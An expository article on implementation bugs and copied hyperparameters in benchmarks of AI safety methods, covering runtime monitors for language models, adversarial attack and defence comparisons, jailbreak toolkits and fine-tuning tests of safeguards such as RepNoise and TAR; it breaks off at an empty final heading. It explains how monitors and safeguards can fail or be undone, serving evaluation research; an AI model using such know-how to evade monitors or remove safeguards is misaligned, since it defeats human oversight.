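# Implementation Errors and Reused Hyperparameters in Benchmarks of AI Safety Methods

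## What a benchmark of safety methods claims, and two ways the claim can fail

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks compare models. *CoderUJB* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, tested language models on 2,239 Java programming questions from 17 open-source projects and scored them mainly by how often their answers ran successfully inside those projects. A benchmark of safety methods keeps the models and data the same and varies the safety method, which is a technique meant to make a model safer or to detect unsafe behaviour. The method may be a monitor, which watches a model's outputs or internal states and raises an alert; a defence against hostile prompts; unlearning, which tries to remove some piece of knowledge from a trained model; or alignment training. The result is a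 ranking, which is a claim of the form "method A does better than method B".

A model comes more or less finished, as a file of weights or a service that answers requests. A method usually comes as a description in a paper, perhaps with code that its inventors wrote for other models and other data. The people who run the benchmark have to turn that description into a program that runs on the benchmark's models. They also have to set the values that the description leaves open, called hyperparameters, such as which layer of the network to read, how many samples to draw, and above what score to raise the alert. A benchmark of methods requires far more of this work than a benchmark of models, though the wording of a prompt matters there too. Zeng and colleagues found that adding some of the surrounding program to the prompt can raise scores.

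The score in the results table therefore measures one program run with one set of hyperparameter values, while the conclusion is about a method. That conclusion can be wrong for two reasons. First, the program may not do what the method's description prescribes, which is an implementation error. Second, even if the program is correct, researchers may have copied the hyperparameters from earlier work without new tuning. Those settings may suit method A and severely hurt the performance of method B, in which case the ranking largely reflects the choice of settings.

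### A benchmark of eight monitors

*Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents what it describes as the first public benchmark of monitors that work while a language model is still writing. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a monitor could in principle stop a bad answer partway through. In a pilot study, people who saw only the first quarter of each answer recognised about 88% of the false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For short Python programs, the first quarter was enough in only 8% of cases.

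The benchmark has eight monitors, eight language models, seven datasets and five metrics. A metric is the rule, and the code for it, that turns a method's behaviour into a number. The Random monitor raises alerts at random and serves as a baseline. SelfCheckGPT prompts a language model to judge whether the text so far is acceptable. The box-based method records the range of values that the network's neurons take on safe inputs and raises an alert when too many tokens produce values outside that range. The quantitative method groups recorded internal states into clusters and measures the distance from a new state to the nearest cluster centre. The other four monitors use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Average and maximum entropy measure how spread out the probabilities for the next token were, and average and maximum likelihood measure how improbable the chosen tokens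 were.

Several of these techniques were developed for other purposes. The box-based and quantitative methods were designed to detect novel inputs to neural networks, and SelfCheckGPT was designed to detect hallucinations, or invented facts. Xie and colleagues adapted these methods to their setting, acknowledging that the originals might not apply directly.

Five of the models are open (LLaMA, LLaMA2, Alpaca, Vicuna and CodeLLaMA, each with about seven billion parameters) and three are OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The datasets cover question answering, continuation of toxic and harmless text, translation and programming, and the meaning of "unsafe" changes with the task. An answer to a question is unsafe if a specially trained version of GPT-3 classifies it as untrue, and a text continuation is unsafe if Google's Perspective API rates it as toxic. Translations are assessed by their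 BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and code by whether it passes its unit tests.

Xie and colleagues ran only six monitors on the three GPT models, because nobody outside OpenAI can read those models' internal states, and used only 100 examples per dataset there to limit cost. The open models alone give 176 combinations of monitor, model and dataset, each with five numbers. Based on these results, they recommend the box-based method for question answering and translation when safety matters most, and the monitors that read token probabilities for a balance of accuracy and speed. A wrong line of code or a badly chosen setting could make this advice wrong.

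### How a monitor is scored

Most monitors score each output and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. We can count the alerts at two thresholds for a hypothetical monitor that has scored 100 outputs, 20 of them unsafe.

| | Outputs | Alerts at threshold 0.8 | Alerts at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Safe | 80 | 8 | 24 |

Recall is the share of unsafe outputs on which the monitor raises an alert, so a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs on which the monitor raises an alert. At the higher threshold, recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 0.10. Lowering the threshold raises them to 0.90 and 0.30. Each such pair is an operating point, and which of these two is better depends on how harmful a missed unsafe output is compared with a false alarm.

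AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. In the example, joining the known points with straight lines gives an area of 0.87. Pairing each of the 20 unsafe outputs with each of the 80 safe ones makes 1,600 pairs, and AUC is also the share of these pairs in which the unsafe output has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

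Besides AUC and running time, Xie and colleagues use three metrics that depend on the threshold. Safety gain rises with the unsafe outputs a monitor flags, residual hazard with those it misses, and availability cost with its false alarms. A poor threshold can therefore greatly reduce a monitor's safety gain without changing its AUC. On TruthfulQA, the box-based method had the highest safety gain but also a high availability cost, which Xie and colleagues attribute to how often it reported danger. The threshold surely accounts for some of this.

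### Threats to validity

Software engineering papers often include a "threats to validity" section on what might make their results wrong. Xie and colleagues name three threats. The external threat is their selection of monitors, datasets and models, which they defend as representative. The internal threat is the implementation of the monitors and metrics. To reduce it, they built on existing work and had two people "with solid programming and LLMs knowledge" verify the code. The construct threat is the configuration of the monitors. They followed the settings and hyperparameters of existing work because, they say, there were few earlier benchmarks of this kind.

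Relying on earlier work is thus the remedy for both the code and the settings. It is safer for the code, because a correct formula stays correct when the model changes, but a setting may not.

The vocabulary comes from experimental methodology in psychology and education, where the list of threats to validity has grown over time. According to The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, Donald Campbell's 1957 article listed eight threats to internal validity and four to external validity, Cook and Campbell's 1979 book listed 33 threats, and its 2002 successor by Shadish, Cook and Campbell listed 37. Wohlin and colleagues adapted the scheme to software engineering experiments, grouping threats under conclusion, internal, construct and external validity.

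Cantone (2015), in lecture slides for software engineers, defines conclusion validity as the presence of a statistically significant relationship between treatment and outcome. In a benchmark of monitors, the treatment is the monitor and the outcome is its score. On TruthfulQA with Vicuna, average entropy has an AUC of 0.79 and SelfCheckGPT has an AUC of 0.76, but the results table gives no error bars, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap is due to chance. Xie and colleagues have no heading for threats to conclusion validity.

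Internal validity concerns the cause of a difference, assuming the difference is real. The Incidental Economist describes it as the validity of inferences about whether an observed covariation between treatment and outcome "reflects a causal relationship". If average entropy beats SelfCheckGPT because of a bug in the SelfCheckGPT code, the covariation exists but the stated cause is false.

Construct validity is about whether a benchmark measures the concepts it names. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) defines a construct as a concept that researchers cannot measure directly and therefore represent by indicators. Safety is a construct, and its indicator can be far from the usual meaning of the word. In the translation results, an "unsafe" output is a translation with a poor BLEU score, so a reader who takes "unsafe" to mean harmful will misread those rows. The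 methods are constructs too. A conclusion about SelfCheckGPT is based on one program with one prompt and one set of hyperparameter values, and its construct validity depends on whether that program adequately represents the method.

External validity is whether the relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measurements. Results from eight language models, all from early 2024 or before, are weak evidence of how the same monitors would rank on 2026 models, even if the code was written carefully.

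Of the threats on the older lists, a bug seems closest to unreliable implementation of the treatment, but it can bias a result instead of adding noise. Cantone puts care in the implementation and measurement of an experiment under conclusion validity. That makes sense for a trial in which many teachers deliver a programme, some well and some badly, because the variation between them can hide the programme's effect. With a bug in a monitor, the same faulty line runs on every output and can push the score the same way each time, in which case more data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

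Mono-operation bias, which means representing a construct by a single version of it, fits the problem of settings much better. *Threats to Construct Validity* gives the example of a study of background music and task performance that only compares music with silence, though the effect would probably vary with the type of music and the volume. Laerd Dissertation, an online guide, also lists this bias among the threats to construct validity. A benchmark that runs each monitor in only one version and at one setting has the same bias.

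Cook and Campbell also list a problem closely related to this bias, confounding a construct with the level at which it was studied. In the music example, a researcher would make this mistake by playing everything at one volume and then drawing conclusions about music in general. Similarly, monitor A might beat monitor B when A draws twenty samples per output but lose to it when A draws three. A benchmark that tested A only with three samples would show that B wins at that setting, but not that B is better in general.

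Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) argue in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* that the most important contingencies are usually those that change the sign of an effect, and that changes in its size matter less. For a ranking, the sign is almost all that matters. The ranking stands if a different number of samples only narrows A's lead, but if the lead reverses, the ranking depended on the number of samples.

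### Where authors file a bug

These definitions do not settle which kind of validity a coding error threatens, and authors disagree. Xie and colleagues put such errors under internal validity. Zeng and colleagues also name potential bugs in their implementation as the main internal threat, and they reserve construct validity for the choice of metrics. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023), which compares techniques for repairing badly designed neural networks, likewise discusses incorrect implementations under internal validity and the correct measurement of performance under construct validity.

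Ledel and Herbold (2021) do the opposite in *Broccoli*, which compares techniques that search a program's source files for the cause of a reported bug. It is also a benchmark of methods, though not of safety methods. They name the implementation of the competing techniques and of the metrics as the main threat to construct validity. They put the power of their statistical tests under internal validity. Cantone's scheme would place it under conclusion validity, where Kim and colleagues discuss their own statistics.

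There are good arguments for classing a bug in one method's code as a threat to either internal or construct validity. Internal validity requires ruling out rival explanations, and the bug is a rival explanation for that method's low score. The bug also threatens construct validity, because a faulty version of a technique is not the technique that the conclusion names. The authors' response to the threat hardly depends on the label. Ledel and Herbold reviewed existing implementations and changed only what they needed to fit them into their own tool. Kim and colleagues relied on widely used libraries, and Zeng and colleagues reviewed and published their code. The label does matter to readers who search by heading, because the "construct" section covers the settings in one paper and the code in another.

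### A working rule and three cases

It is more useful to sort failures by whether the code meets its specification, the written statement of what a method or metric should compute, including its formulas, prompts and stated settings. Code that departs from its specification has an implementation error. A construct problem occurs when the code meets its specification but computes something other than what the conclusion names. Comparing the code with the specification line by line can reveal an implementation error but not a construct problem, because code with only a construct problem matches its specification.

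Ledel and Herbold found a clear instance of the construct problem in the benchmark they inherited. Its design called for searching the project's files as they stood at major releases. For 562 of 5,190 bug reports, none of the files that developers later corrected existed in the searched release, so no technique could have found them. When they used versions closer to the date of each report, the number fell to 130, and the mean average precision of their own technique (a measure of how high the right files come in its list) rose from 0.505 to 0.587. The old procedure followed its design, but it partly measured whether files had been moved or renamed.

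Suppose a programmer makes a sign error in the code for AUC, so that it counts the pairs in which the safe output has the higher score. The monitor from the table drops from 0.87 to 0.13, while a worse monitor with a true AUC of 0.60 gets 0.40 and ranks above it. By the rule, this is an implementation error, since the specification of AUC counts the opposite pairs. One could again dispute which heading it belongs under. The error affects every monitor in the same way, so the gap between the two scores still comes from the monitors, and one might say that internal validity is intact but the number no longer measures detection. I doubt the choice of heading matters, since the code has to be corrected either way.

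A monitor run with a substitute model is harder to classify. The version of SelfCheckGPT that Xie and colleagues chose puts its questions to another language model, and they used Alpaca "due to the budget limit". They state this in their appendix, so Alpaca is part of the benchmark's specification and the code presumably meets it. But a stronger model might have answered the questions better, so a conclusion about SelfCheckGPT that doesn't mention the substitution has a construct problem. If they had made the same substitution without disclosing it, in code that was supposed to call a different model, it would have been an implementation error. The rule should therefore add that code is judged against the benchmark's own stated specification, and that the conclusion should be worded to reflect any disclosed departure from the method's original paper.

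It is unclear from the results whether the substitution did any damage. On two of the question-answering datasets, SelfCheckGPT has AUCs of 0.40 and 0.44 when the monitored model is Alpaca itself, and at least 0.67 on every other model. The quantitative method, which consults no other model, also drops on Alpaca, to 0.37 and 0.45. SelfCheckGPT's low AUCs could come from Alpaca checking its own answers or from something about Alpaca that makes it hard to monitor, and only a run with a different questioner could separate the two explanations.

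In the last case, a team benchmarking unlearning methods copies a learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes a model's weights, from a paper on a smaller model. The specification gives the copied value and the code uses it, so a reviewer who checks one against the other will pass it. By the rule, there is no implementation error. Kim and colleagues would disagree, at least if the value turned out to be too large, because they count too large a learning rate among the faults that developers make in source code, alongside an unsuitable activation function or a missing layer. Their usage is sensible for repairing a model that performs poorly, where it makes no difference whether somebody mistyped the value or copied it faithfully.

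The difference between a coding error and an unsuitable hyperparameter matters a great deal in a benchmark, because the two have to be found in different ways. Kim and colleagues identify a wrong learning rate by trying alternatives, not by reading it, and they count the fault as fixed when performance over several runs improves by a statistically significant amount. Until someone does this for the larger model, nobody knows whether the copied rate suits it. The benchmark has measured the unlearning method at an earlier paper's learning rate, and a conclusion worded that way would have no construct validity problem.

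## Implementing the methods being compared

A team that benchmarks safety methods can run each method's reference implementation, which is the code its own authors released, or rewrite every method to fit a common interface. If a method was designed for a different kind of model, the team has to adapt it first. Large benchmarks often mix these approaches.

The best reason to run the reference implementation is that papers leave things out. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines Sabre, a method that filters inputs to protect a classifier against deliberate manipulation. After Carlini reported a flaw, Sabre's developers released new code with an extra step that rounds the input. They told him the step had always been part of the method and that they had left it out of the paper as an unimportant detail. Carlini thinks they added it to block his attack.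 If the developers are right, anyone who had programmed Sabre from the paper would have built a different method.

Released code can be wrong too, as Sabre's was. It also comes with its own prompts, data loading and model settings, so if each method runs in its own repository, a difference in scores may come from any of these. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), gives an example. A model trained under one system message may look robust but overcautious under that message, and less robust and less overcautious under another.

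Reimplementing the methods removes those differences, because every method then gets the same prompts and data. It may also reveal mistakes in the original code. But one team then has to program a dozen or more methods that other people invented, and code that runs and gives a plausible number may still implement the method incorrectly.

Several monitors in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues had to be adapted, and adaptation can introduce a different kind of error. The code for an adapted method can follow its new specification exactly and still have little in common with the method it is named after.

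### DeepSec

An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a classifier misclassify it, such as a picture of a 3 that the classifier labels as an 8. An attack is a program that searches for such changes, and a defence is meant to keep the classifier correct despite them. In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented a platform for comparing attacks and defences on equal terms, with the methods re-implemented to fit one interface. The platform's web page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences.

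Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, examined four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. FGSM, BIM and PGD may change every pixel of an image by up to a fixed amount, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM takes one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. JSMA changes only a few pixels. An attack's success rate is the share of images on which it fools the classifier.

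| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, run on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | Official version in CleverHans, a public library |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same model. The figures for BIM and PGD come from other researchers' experiments, so a different classifier could explain part of the gap.

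Random variation between runs does not explain the FGSM gap. Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times and got a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% was therefore a typical result of that code, and 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean. The same figures cast doubt on DeepSec's comparisons between attacks, which had no error bars. If every attack varied as much as FGSM, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, which is larger than the 6.8-point gap between BIM and PGD.

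Carlini checked one defence, PGD adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the classifier during training and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. The original method trains only on these examples, but DeepSec's version also used clean images. It also used a smaller network than the method calls for and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DeepSec then ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above this one, contradicting earlier work. Carlini says only that the implementation differences may be the cause, and this caution seems right because he did not report a run with them corrected. Under the working rule in the previous section, the use of clean images is the clearest implementation error. The network and the length of training are settings, and if Ling and colleagues disclosed them, the fault is in stating a conclusion about the method without mentioning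 those settings.

Correct code would not have prevented other problems. Ling and colleagues described their test as one in which the attacker has full access to the defence, but they created their adversarial examples on an undefended classifier and then tried them on the defended ones. They also tried only the examples that had fooled the undefended classifier, so the table of percentages makes an attack called LLC look better than a stronger one, ILLC. LLC had fooled the undefended classifier on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those examples, or about 52, also fooled the classifier with PGD adversarial training. ILLC had fooled the undefended classifier on all 1,000 images, and 16.3% of its examples, or 163, fooled the defended one.

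Carlini examined only five of the 29 implementations, and he did not pick them at random. Still, CleverHans already had correct versions of all five, and Ling and colleagues had not compared theirs with them. Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference that had accepted the DeepSec paper. Ling and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, although they may have answered in the online issue threads, where Carlini reported the FGSM problem.

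*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a later comparison of attacks and defences, cited the critique and used the original authors' code and trained models expressly to prevent implementation errors. Researchers also began to rely on standard attack suites such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning by the user. This saves each team from writing its own attacks, but the suite doesn't adapt to the defence under test. The Sabre paper had treated AutoAttack as adaptive, while AutoAttack's creators describe it as a complement to attacks designed for a particular defence.

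*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and others, 2019) provides a checklist of what a sound test should include. Applying it took manual work, so Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated part of it in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They devised six indicators that detect when an attack's search has gone wrong, along with a fix for each kind of failure, and tried them on more than 15 models. Two of the failures were newly identified and affected many popular attack implementations.

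### Why the errors have a direction

An attack searches for adversarial examples, and the classifier's output confirms each success. A bug in the search will usually make the attack miss adversarial examples that exist but cannot make it report false ones, so every defence tested against it looks better than it is. DeepSec's claim that all the defences were "more or less" effective is the kind of conclusion such errors produce, though the replayed examples probably contributed as much as the bugs.

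The errors rarely raise all defences' scores by the same amount, so they can distort a ranking. Suppose a working attack fools defence A on 90 of 100 images and defence B on 50. A faulty version might fool them on 20 and 15, a difference small enough to be luck.

A bug can also favour one defence alone. The Sabre paper reported that the best attacks succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs), against 29% for the best earlier defence. Sabre's evaluation code unnecessarily replaced part of the information that guides an attack's search with a crude estimate. When Carlini removed the one line responsible, attacks succeeded on every image. He also broke two later revisions of the code, each time finding another fault that misdirected the search.

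The Sabre paper also had an error in its baseline. It reported that attacks against PGD adversarial training succeeded over 70% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but with a correct implementation they succeed about 11% of the time. This error and the faulty attack used on Sabre both exaggerated Sabre's advantage. Such bias can occur without anyone intending it, because authors have much more reason to look for a bug when their own method does badly than when a competing method does.

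An error in the rules of the attack, such as the limit on how far it may change an image, has the opposite effect. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that an attack on a defence Fort had co-invented was supposed to change no pixel by more than 8/255 but went as high as 160/255. Within the intended limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Fort had an interest in finding this error, but anyone with the attacked images can measure how much the pixels changed.

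Both kinds of error appear in code for testing language models. Some jailbreak attacks search over tokens, but users of a hosted model can only send text, and some token sequences can't be produced from any text. Earlier toolkits tried to filter these out by checking each segment of the prompt separately, so they missed sequences that become impossible where two segments meet. As a result, attacks were credited with prompts that no user could type. In 3,000 attack runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, the filter in *AdversariaLLM* caught 2% more impossible sequences, and 94% of the runs contained some. Yet after the researchers fixed this and several other faults in the handling of tokens, the measured success of one attack rose by up to 28% on some models, so the errors that weakened the attack must have outweighed those that helped it.

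Bugs in a monitor's code can also make its measured performance too low or too high. A bug that scrambles the scores pulls AUC towards 0.5 and makes the monitor look useless. If a programmer builds the box-based monitor from safe outputs and accidentally leaves the same outputs in the test set, those outputs fall inside the box by construction, so the monitor raises no false alarms on them and its AUC is too high.

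### Two safeguards tested again

A test can give a misleading result even when its code is correct. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-ran published tests of RepNoise and TAR. These safeguards are meant to last even if other people train a model further after its release, so the tests involve training the model further and then taking a measurement. Carlini is a co-author of this paper too, so much of the evidence in this area comes from one investigator.

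For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the released model and the original data, hyperparameters and code. Their only change was to shuffle the training data. The original code did not shuffle the data and always chose the most probable next token, so it gave the same result every time. They did five runs with different random seeds. The published harmfulness scores were within the range of the five runs, but at two of the learning rates the highest score was almost the same as for the model without the safeguard.

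TAR is meant to make a model do no better than guessing (25%) on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge. In the published results for three of the tests, the biology score stayed at about 25% in two and rose to about 45% in the third. Qi and colleagues repeated each of the three tests five times, and the highest score for each was above 60%.

The published numbers were real and reproducible, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. The highest of the five runs matters most for a claim that a safeguard withstands a determined opponent, while a claim about the typical effect needs the average. One run can't establish either, so if a benchmark ranks two safeguards on one run each, their order may be due to chance.

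Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the trainer, the program that runs the training steps, with one from a widely used library, keeping the model, data and hyperparameters the same. Both safeguards did worse under the new trainer, and their results varied less between runs. For RepNoise, the two programs also differed slightly in which tokens counted towards the training error, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. But it shows that a list of hyperparameters can leave much of an experiment unspecified.

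Qi and colleagues also changed the prompt template, the standard text that surrounds a question. The usual WMDP test presents the bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on that test. When Qi and colleagues put the question in the model's own chat format, the model mostly wrote free text, so they had GPT-4o and human readers extract its answers. The score rose above 45%. They changed the template and the way answers were read at the same time, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the template. TAR's developers later corrected a problem in the training data and released a second version, which showed no such jump.

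None of this is clearly an implementation error, because no specification defined the correct trainer, seed or template. A benchmark's specification should therefore include all three, along with the exact model version.

### Two monitors under old names

Xie and colleagues explain in an appendix how they changed the methods they borrowed. SelfCheckGPT was designed to detect invented facts by sampling several answers to the same question. The answers should agree if the model knows the subject and diverge if it is making things up. Xie and colleagues started from a variant in which a second language model reads a context and a sentence and judges whether the context supports the sentence.

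They reworded this question to suit each kind of safety. For toxicity, it became "Are the following sentences toxic?", followed by the partial output, and the monitor raises an alert if Alpaca answers yes. The new wording matters more than the choice of Alpaca, which the previous section discussed. The toxicity question contains no context, so Alpaca isn't asked to compare the model's answer with its other answers, which was the central idea of SelfCheckGPT. The monitor is therefore just a language model acting as a judge, and its score, whether low or high, is little evidence of how well SelfCheckGPT works.

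The box-based monitor keeps more of its original design. It still draws a box around recorded neuron values. The original gave a warning when a new input fell outside the box, whereas Xie and colleagues count the tokens that fall outside and compare the count with a threshold.

This count is new, and it depends on the length of the answer. If 2% of tokens fall outside the box by chance, a safe 100-token answer will have two such tokens on average, while a safe 25-token answer will usually have none. Long answers will therefore tend to look more dangerous than short ones unless the code divides the count by length, which the description does not mention.

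The monitor also relies on unsafe outputs being unfamiliar. On TruthfulQA the reverse may well be true, since the popular misconceptions that make an answer false there are very familiar text. The box-based monitor's AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.40 with LLaMA, 0.30 with Alpaca and 0.85 with LLaMA2. If about half of the 817 answers were unsafe, chance would typically move an AUC by only about 0.02, so with LLaMA and Alpaca the monitor was reliably scoring safe answers as more suspicious than unsafe ones. The low values could come from a failed assumption or from a bug in the monitor or the metric, and we can't tell which from the results alone.

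The box-based monitor can probably keep its old name, with a qualifier such as "token count", because it still relies on the box. "SelfCheckGPT" seems like the wrong name for asking Alpaca a single question about toxicity. A name like "Alpaca as judge" would describe what was run, and the text could still credit SelfCheckGPT as the inspiration.

### Checks on method code, in order

The first check is to reproduce one published number before changing anything. For SelfCheckGPT, this would mean running the original question on the original data for detecting invented facts. The team can then reword the question, replace the model that answers it and move to partial outputs, making one change at a time and recording the score after each. If the score collapses, the team knows which change to investigate.

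How close a reproduction should come to the published result depends on how much the result varies between runs. DeepSec's FGSM result has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so it would take 16 runs to bring the standard error of the mean down to 1.7. Even an exact match is limited evidence, because the published run may be unrepresentative. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published RepNoise results exactly by leaving shuffling off, and a team that stopped there would not have learned that those results were unrepresentative.

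If the numbers differ, the next step is to compare intermediate values with those from the reference implementation. An unfinished draft of Carlini's DeepSec critique describes such a comparison. CleverHans and DeepSec used different software frameworks, so he loaded DeepSec's trained weights into a copy of the model that CleverHans could attack. He confirmed that the two models gave the same prediction with the same confidence on every training and test image. Then he ran the CleverHans attack on the copy and fed the resulting images to the original, which had the same error rate on them as the copy. Since the two models behaved identically, the fault had to be in DeepSec's attack code.

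With a language model, a team can compare results at more stages. Using one fixed piece of text, it can check the full prompt after the template is applied, then the token IDs, the internal states or probabilities that the monitor uses, the score for each token and the final score. The first disagreement shows where the error is. *AdversariaLLM* lists faults in widely used model code that these checks should expose, such as chat templates that differ from the developer's own and wrong end-of-turn markers. Some templates insert the current date, so the same code can give different results on different dates.

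Processing several texts of different lengths together can also cause errors. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the standard code generated the same 256 tokens as when it processed one text at a time in only 19% of cases. A corrected version matched in 71%. Because even the corrected version often diverged, checking that scores on fixed text agree within a small tolerance makes more sense than requiring identical generated answers.

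The next step is to run known-answer tests, which are most useful when no reference implementation exists, as with an adapted monitor. For example, if a model assigns probability 1 to the first token of a two-token output and 0.25 to each of four candidates for the second, the entropies are 0 and 1.386 using natural logarithms. Average entropy must then return 0.693 and maximum entropy 1.386.

The same exercise would catch a mismatch in the description of the likelihood monitors. In the main text, Xie and colleagues describe average likelihood as an estimate of a token's probability, but the formula in their appendix averages the negative logarithm of the probability. For chosen tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the formula gives 1.040. A programmer who followed the main text would get 0.375, and the two scores move in opposite directions as the tokens become more probable.

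Some extreme settings also have a correct result that is known in advance. If an attack may change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Sabre's developers reported accuracy of about 93% at that setting. They replied to Carlini that the expectation of chance accuracy was sound in theory, but that no attack was guaranteed to find the necessary changes. This is true, and it means the 93% figure reflected the weakness of the attack.

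Finally, some results can be checked against each other even when nobody knows their correct values. An attack with a larger budget can do everything it could do with a smaller one, so a larger budget should never lower the best result found. DeepSec reported results that break this rule. Its attacks succeeded less often when they could change pixels by up to 0.6 than when they could change them by up to 0.2. Similar checks apply to the monitors in the running example.

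| Monitor | Known-answer test | Relation that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Average and maximum entropy | A model certain of every token gives 0 | The maximum is never below the average |
| Average and maximum likelihood | Two tokens of probability 0.5 each give 0.693 | The maximum never falls as the output grows |
| Box-based | Replaying the text that built the box gives a count of 0 | Adding safe examples to the box never raises the count |
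| Quantitative | A state at a cluster centre gives distance 0 | Adding a centre and keeping the old ones never raises the distance |
| SelfCheckGPT, as adapted | A stand-in model that always answers yes triggers every alert | With fixed replies, the order of the outputs does not matter |

When results break an expected relation, the cause should be investigated, and it may not be a coding error. The draft critique attributes the odd pattern in DeepSec's table to FGSM, which takes a single step and can overshoot when the step is large. In Sabre's results for spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under a PGD attack with 20 steps. The authors explained that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which also removes noise that was there before the attack. That may be so, but an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy against the best available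 attack cannot exceed 83.57%. A test that included the unchanged input among its candidates would have reported accuracy no higher than that.

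## Implementing the metrics and checking the results table

A metric's code is usually much shorter than a method's, but the benchmark uses it to score every method, so one wrong line can corrupt the whole results table. Metrics are also easier to check, because anyone can run them on made-up scores and compare the output with an answer worked out by hand.

### Common errors and how they show

The hypothetical monitor from the first section scored 20 unsafe and 80 safe outputs. At a threshold of 0.8, it raised alerts on 15 of the unsafe outputs and 8 of the safe ones.

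| Error in the metric | Effect on the example monitor | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Score direction reversed | AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.13 | Using the true labels as scores gives an AUC of 0 instead of 1 |
| Safe outputs treated as the positive class | Recall rises from 0.75 to 0.90 | A monitor that flags everything gets a recall of 0 instead of 1 |
| Recall divided by the number of alerts | Recall falls from 0.75 to 0.65 | A monitor that flags everything gets a recall of 0.20 instead of 1 |
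| Ties counted as losses | AUC of its yes-or-no alerts falls from 0.825 to 0.675 | A constant score gives an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5 |
| Averaging in the wrong order | None, since there is only one dataset | Two datasets with a perfect AUC each give an average below 1 |

Two of these errors can cancel out in the AUC. If the code reverses the score and also treats safe outputs as the positive class, AUC returns to 0.87 but recall remains wrong. Each metric therefore needs its own test.

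Ties matter most for monitors with few possible scores. The adapted SelfCheckGPT answers yes or no, so if the AUC is computed from those answers alone, many pairs of outputs will tie. For the example monitor's yes-or-no alerts, 480 of the 1,600 pairs are ties. The AUC is 0.675 if ties count as losses and 0.975 if they count as wins, so the treatment of ties alone could move a monitor from near the bottom of a ranking to the top.

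Averaging is harder to judge because there may be two defensible answers. Suppose a monitor catches 9 of 10 unsafe outputs in one dataset and 30 of 90 in another. The average of the two recalls is 0.62, but pooling the outputs gives 0.39. The choice between them has to be in the specification. Pooling is riskier for AUC, since scores from different datasets may be on different scales. Suppose a monitor gives safe outputs 0.1 and unsafe ones 0.2 in one dataset, and safe outputs 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.9 in another of the same size and composition. Its AUC is 1 in each dataset but 0.75 after pooling, because the unsafe outputs at 0.2 score lower than the safe ones at 0.8.

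### A reversed score or a bad monitor

The box-based monitor's AUC of 0.30 on TruthfulQA with Alpaca would be 0.70 if its score were reversed. To check whether the score is reversed or the monitor is bad, a team can first pass the true labels to the AUC code as scores. If it returns 1, the metric is right, and any reversal must occur before the score reaches it. The team can then count by hand the tokens that fall outside the box in a few answers. Answers with more such tokens should have higher scores. If they do, and the labels are also right, the monitor does tend to give safe answers higher scores than unsafe ones.

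The same monitor has an AUC of 0.85 with LLaMA2. If shared code had reversed every score, correcting it would lower that AUC to 0.15, so a reversal would have to be limited to certain models. SelfCheckGPT and the quantitative method also fall below 0.5 with Alpaca on two of the question-answering datasets, so Alpaca's labels are worth checking. If someone had swapped "safe" and "unsafe" for that model alone, every monitor's AUC on it would be one minus the correct value. Reading twenty of Alpaca's answers next to their labels would probably show whether this happened.

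The direction of a score should come from the method's specification or from data outside the test set. Reversing a score merely because an AUC of 0.70 looks better than 0.30 does not fix an error. A team that picked the better direction for each model after seeing the results could never report an AUC below 0.5, and on small datasets even random guessing would appear slightly better than chance.

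### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

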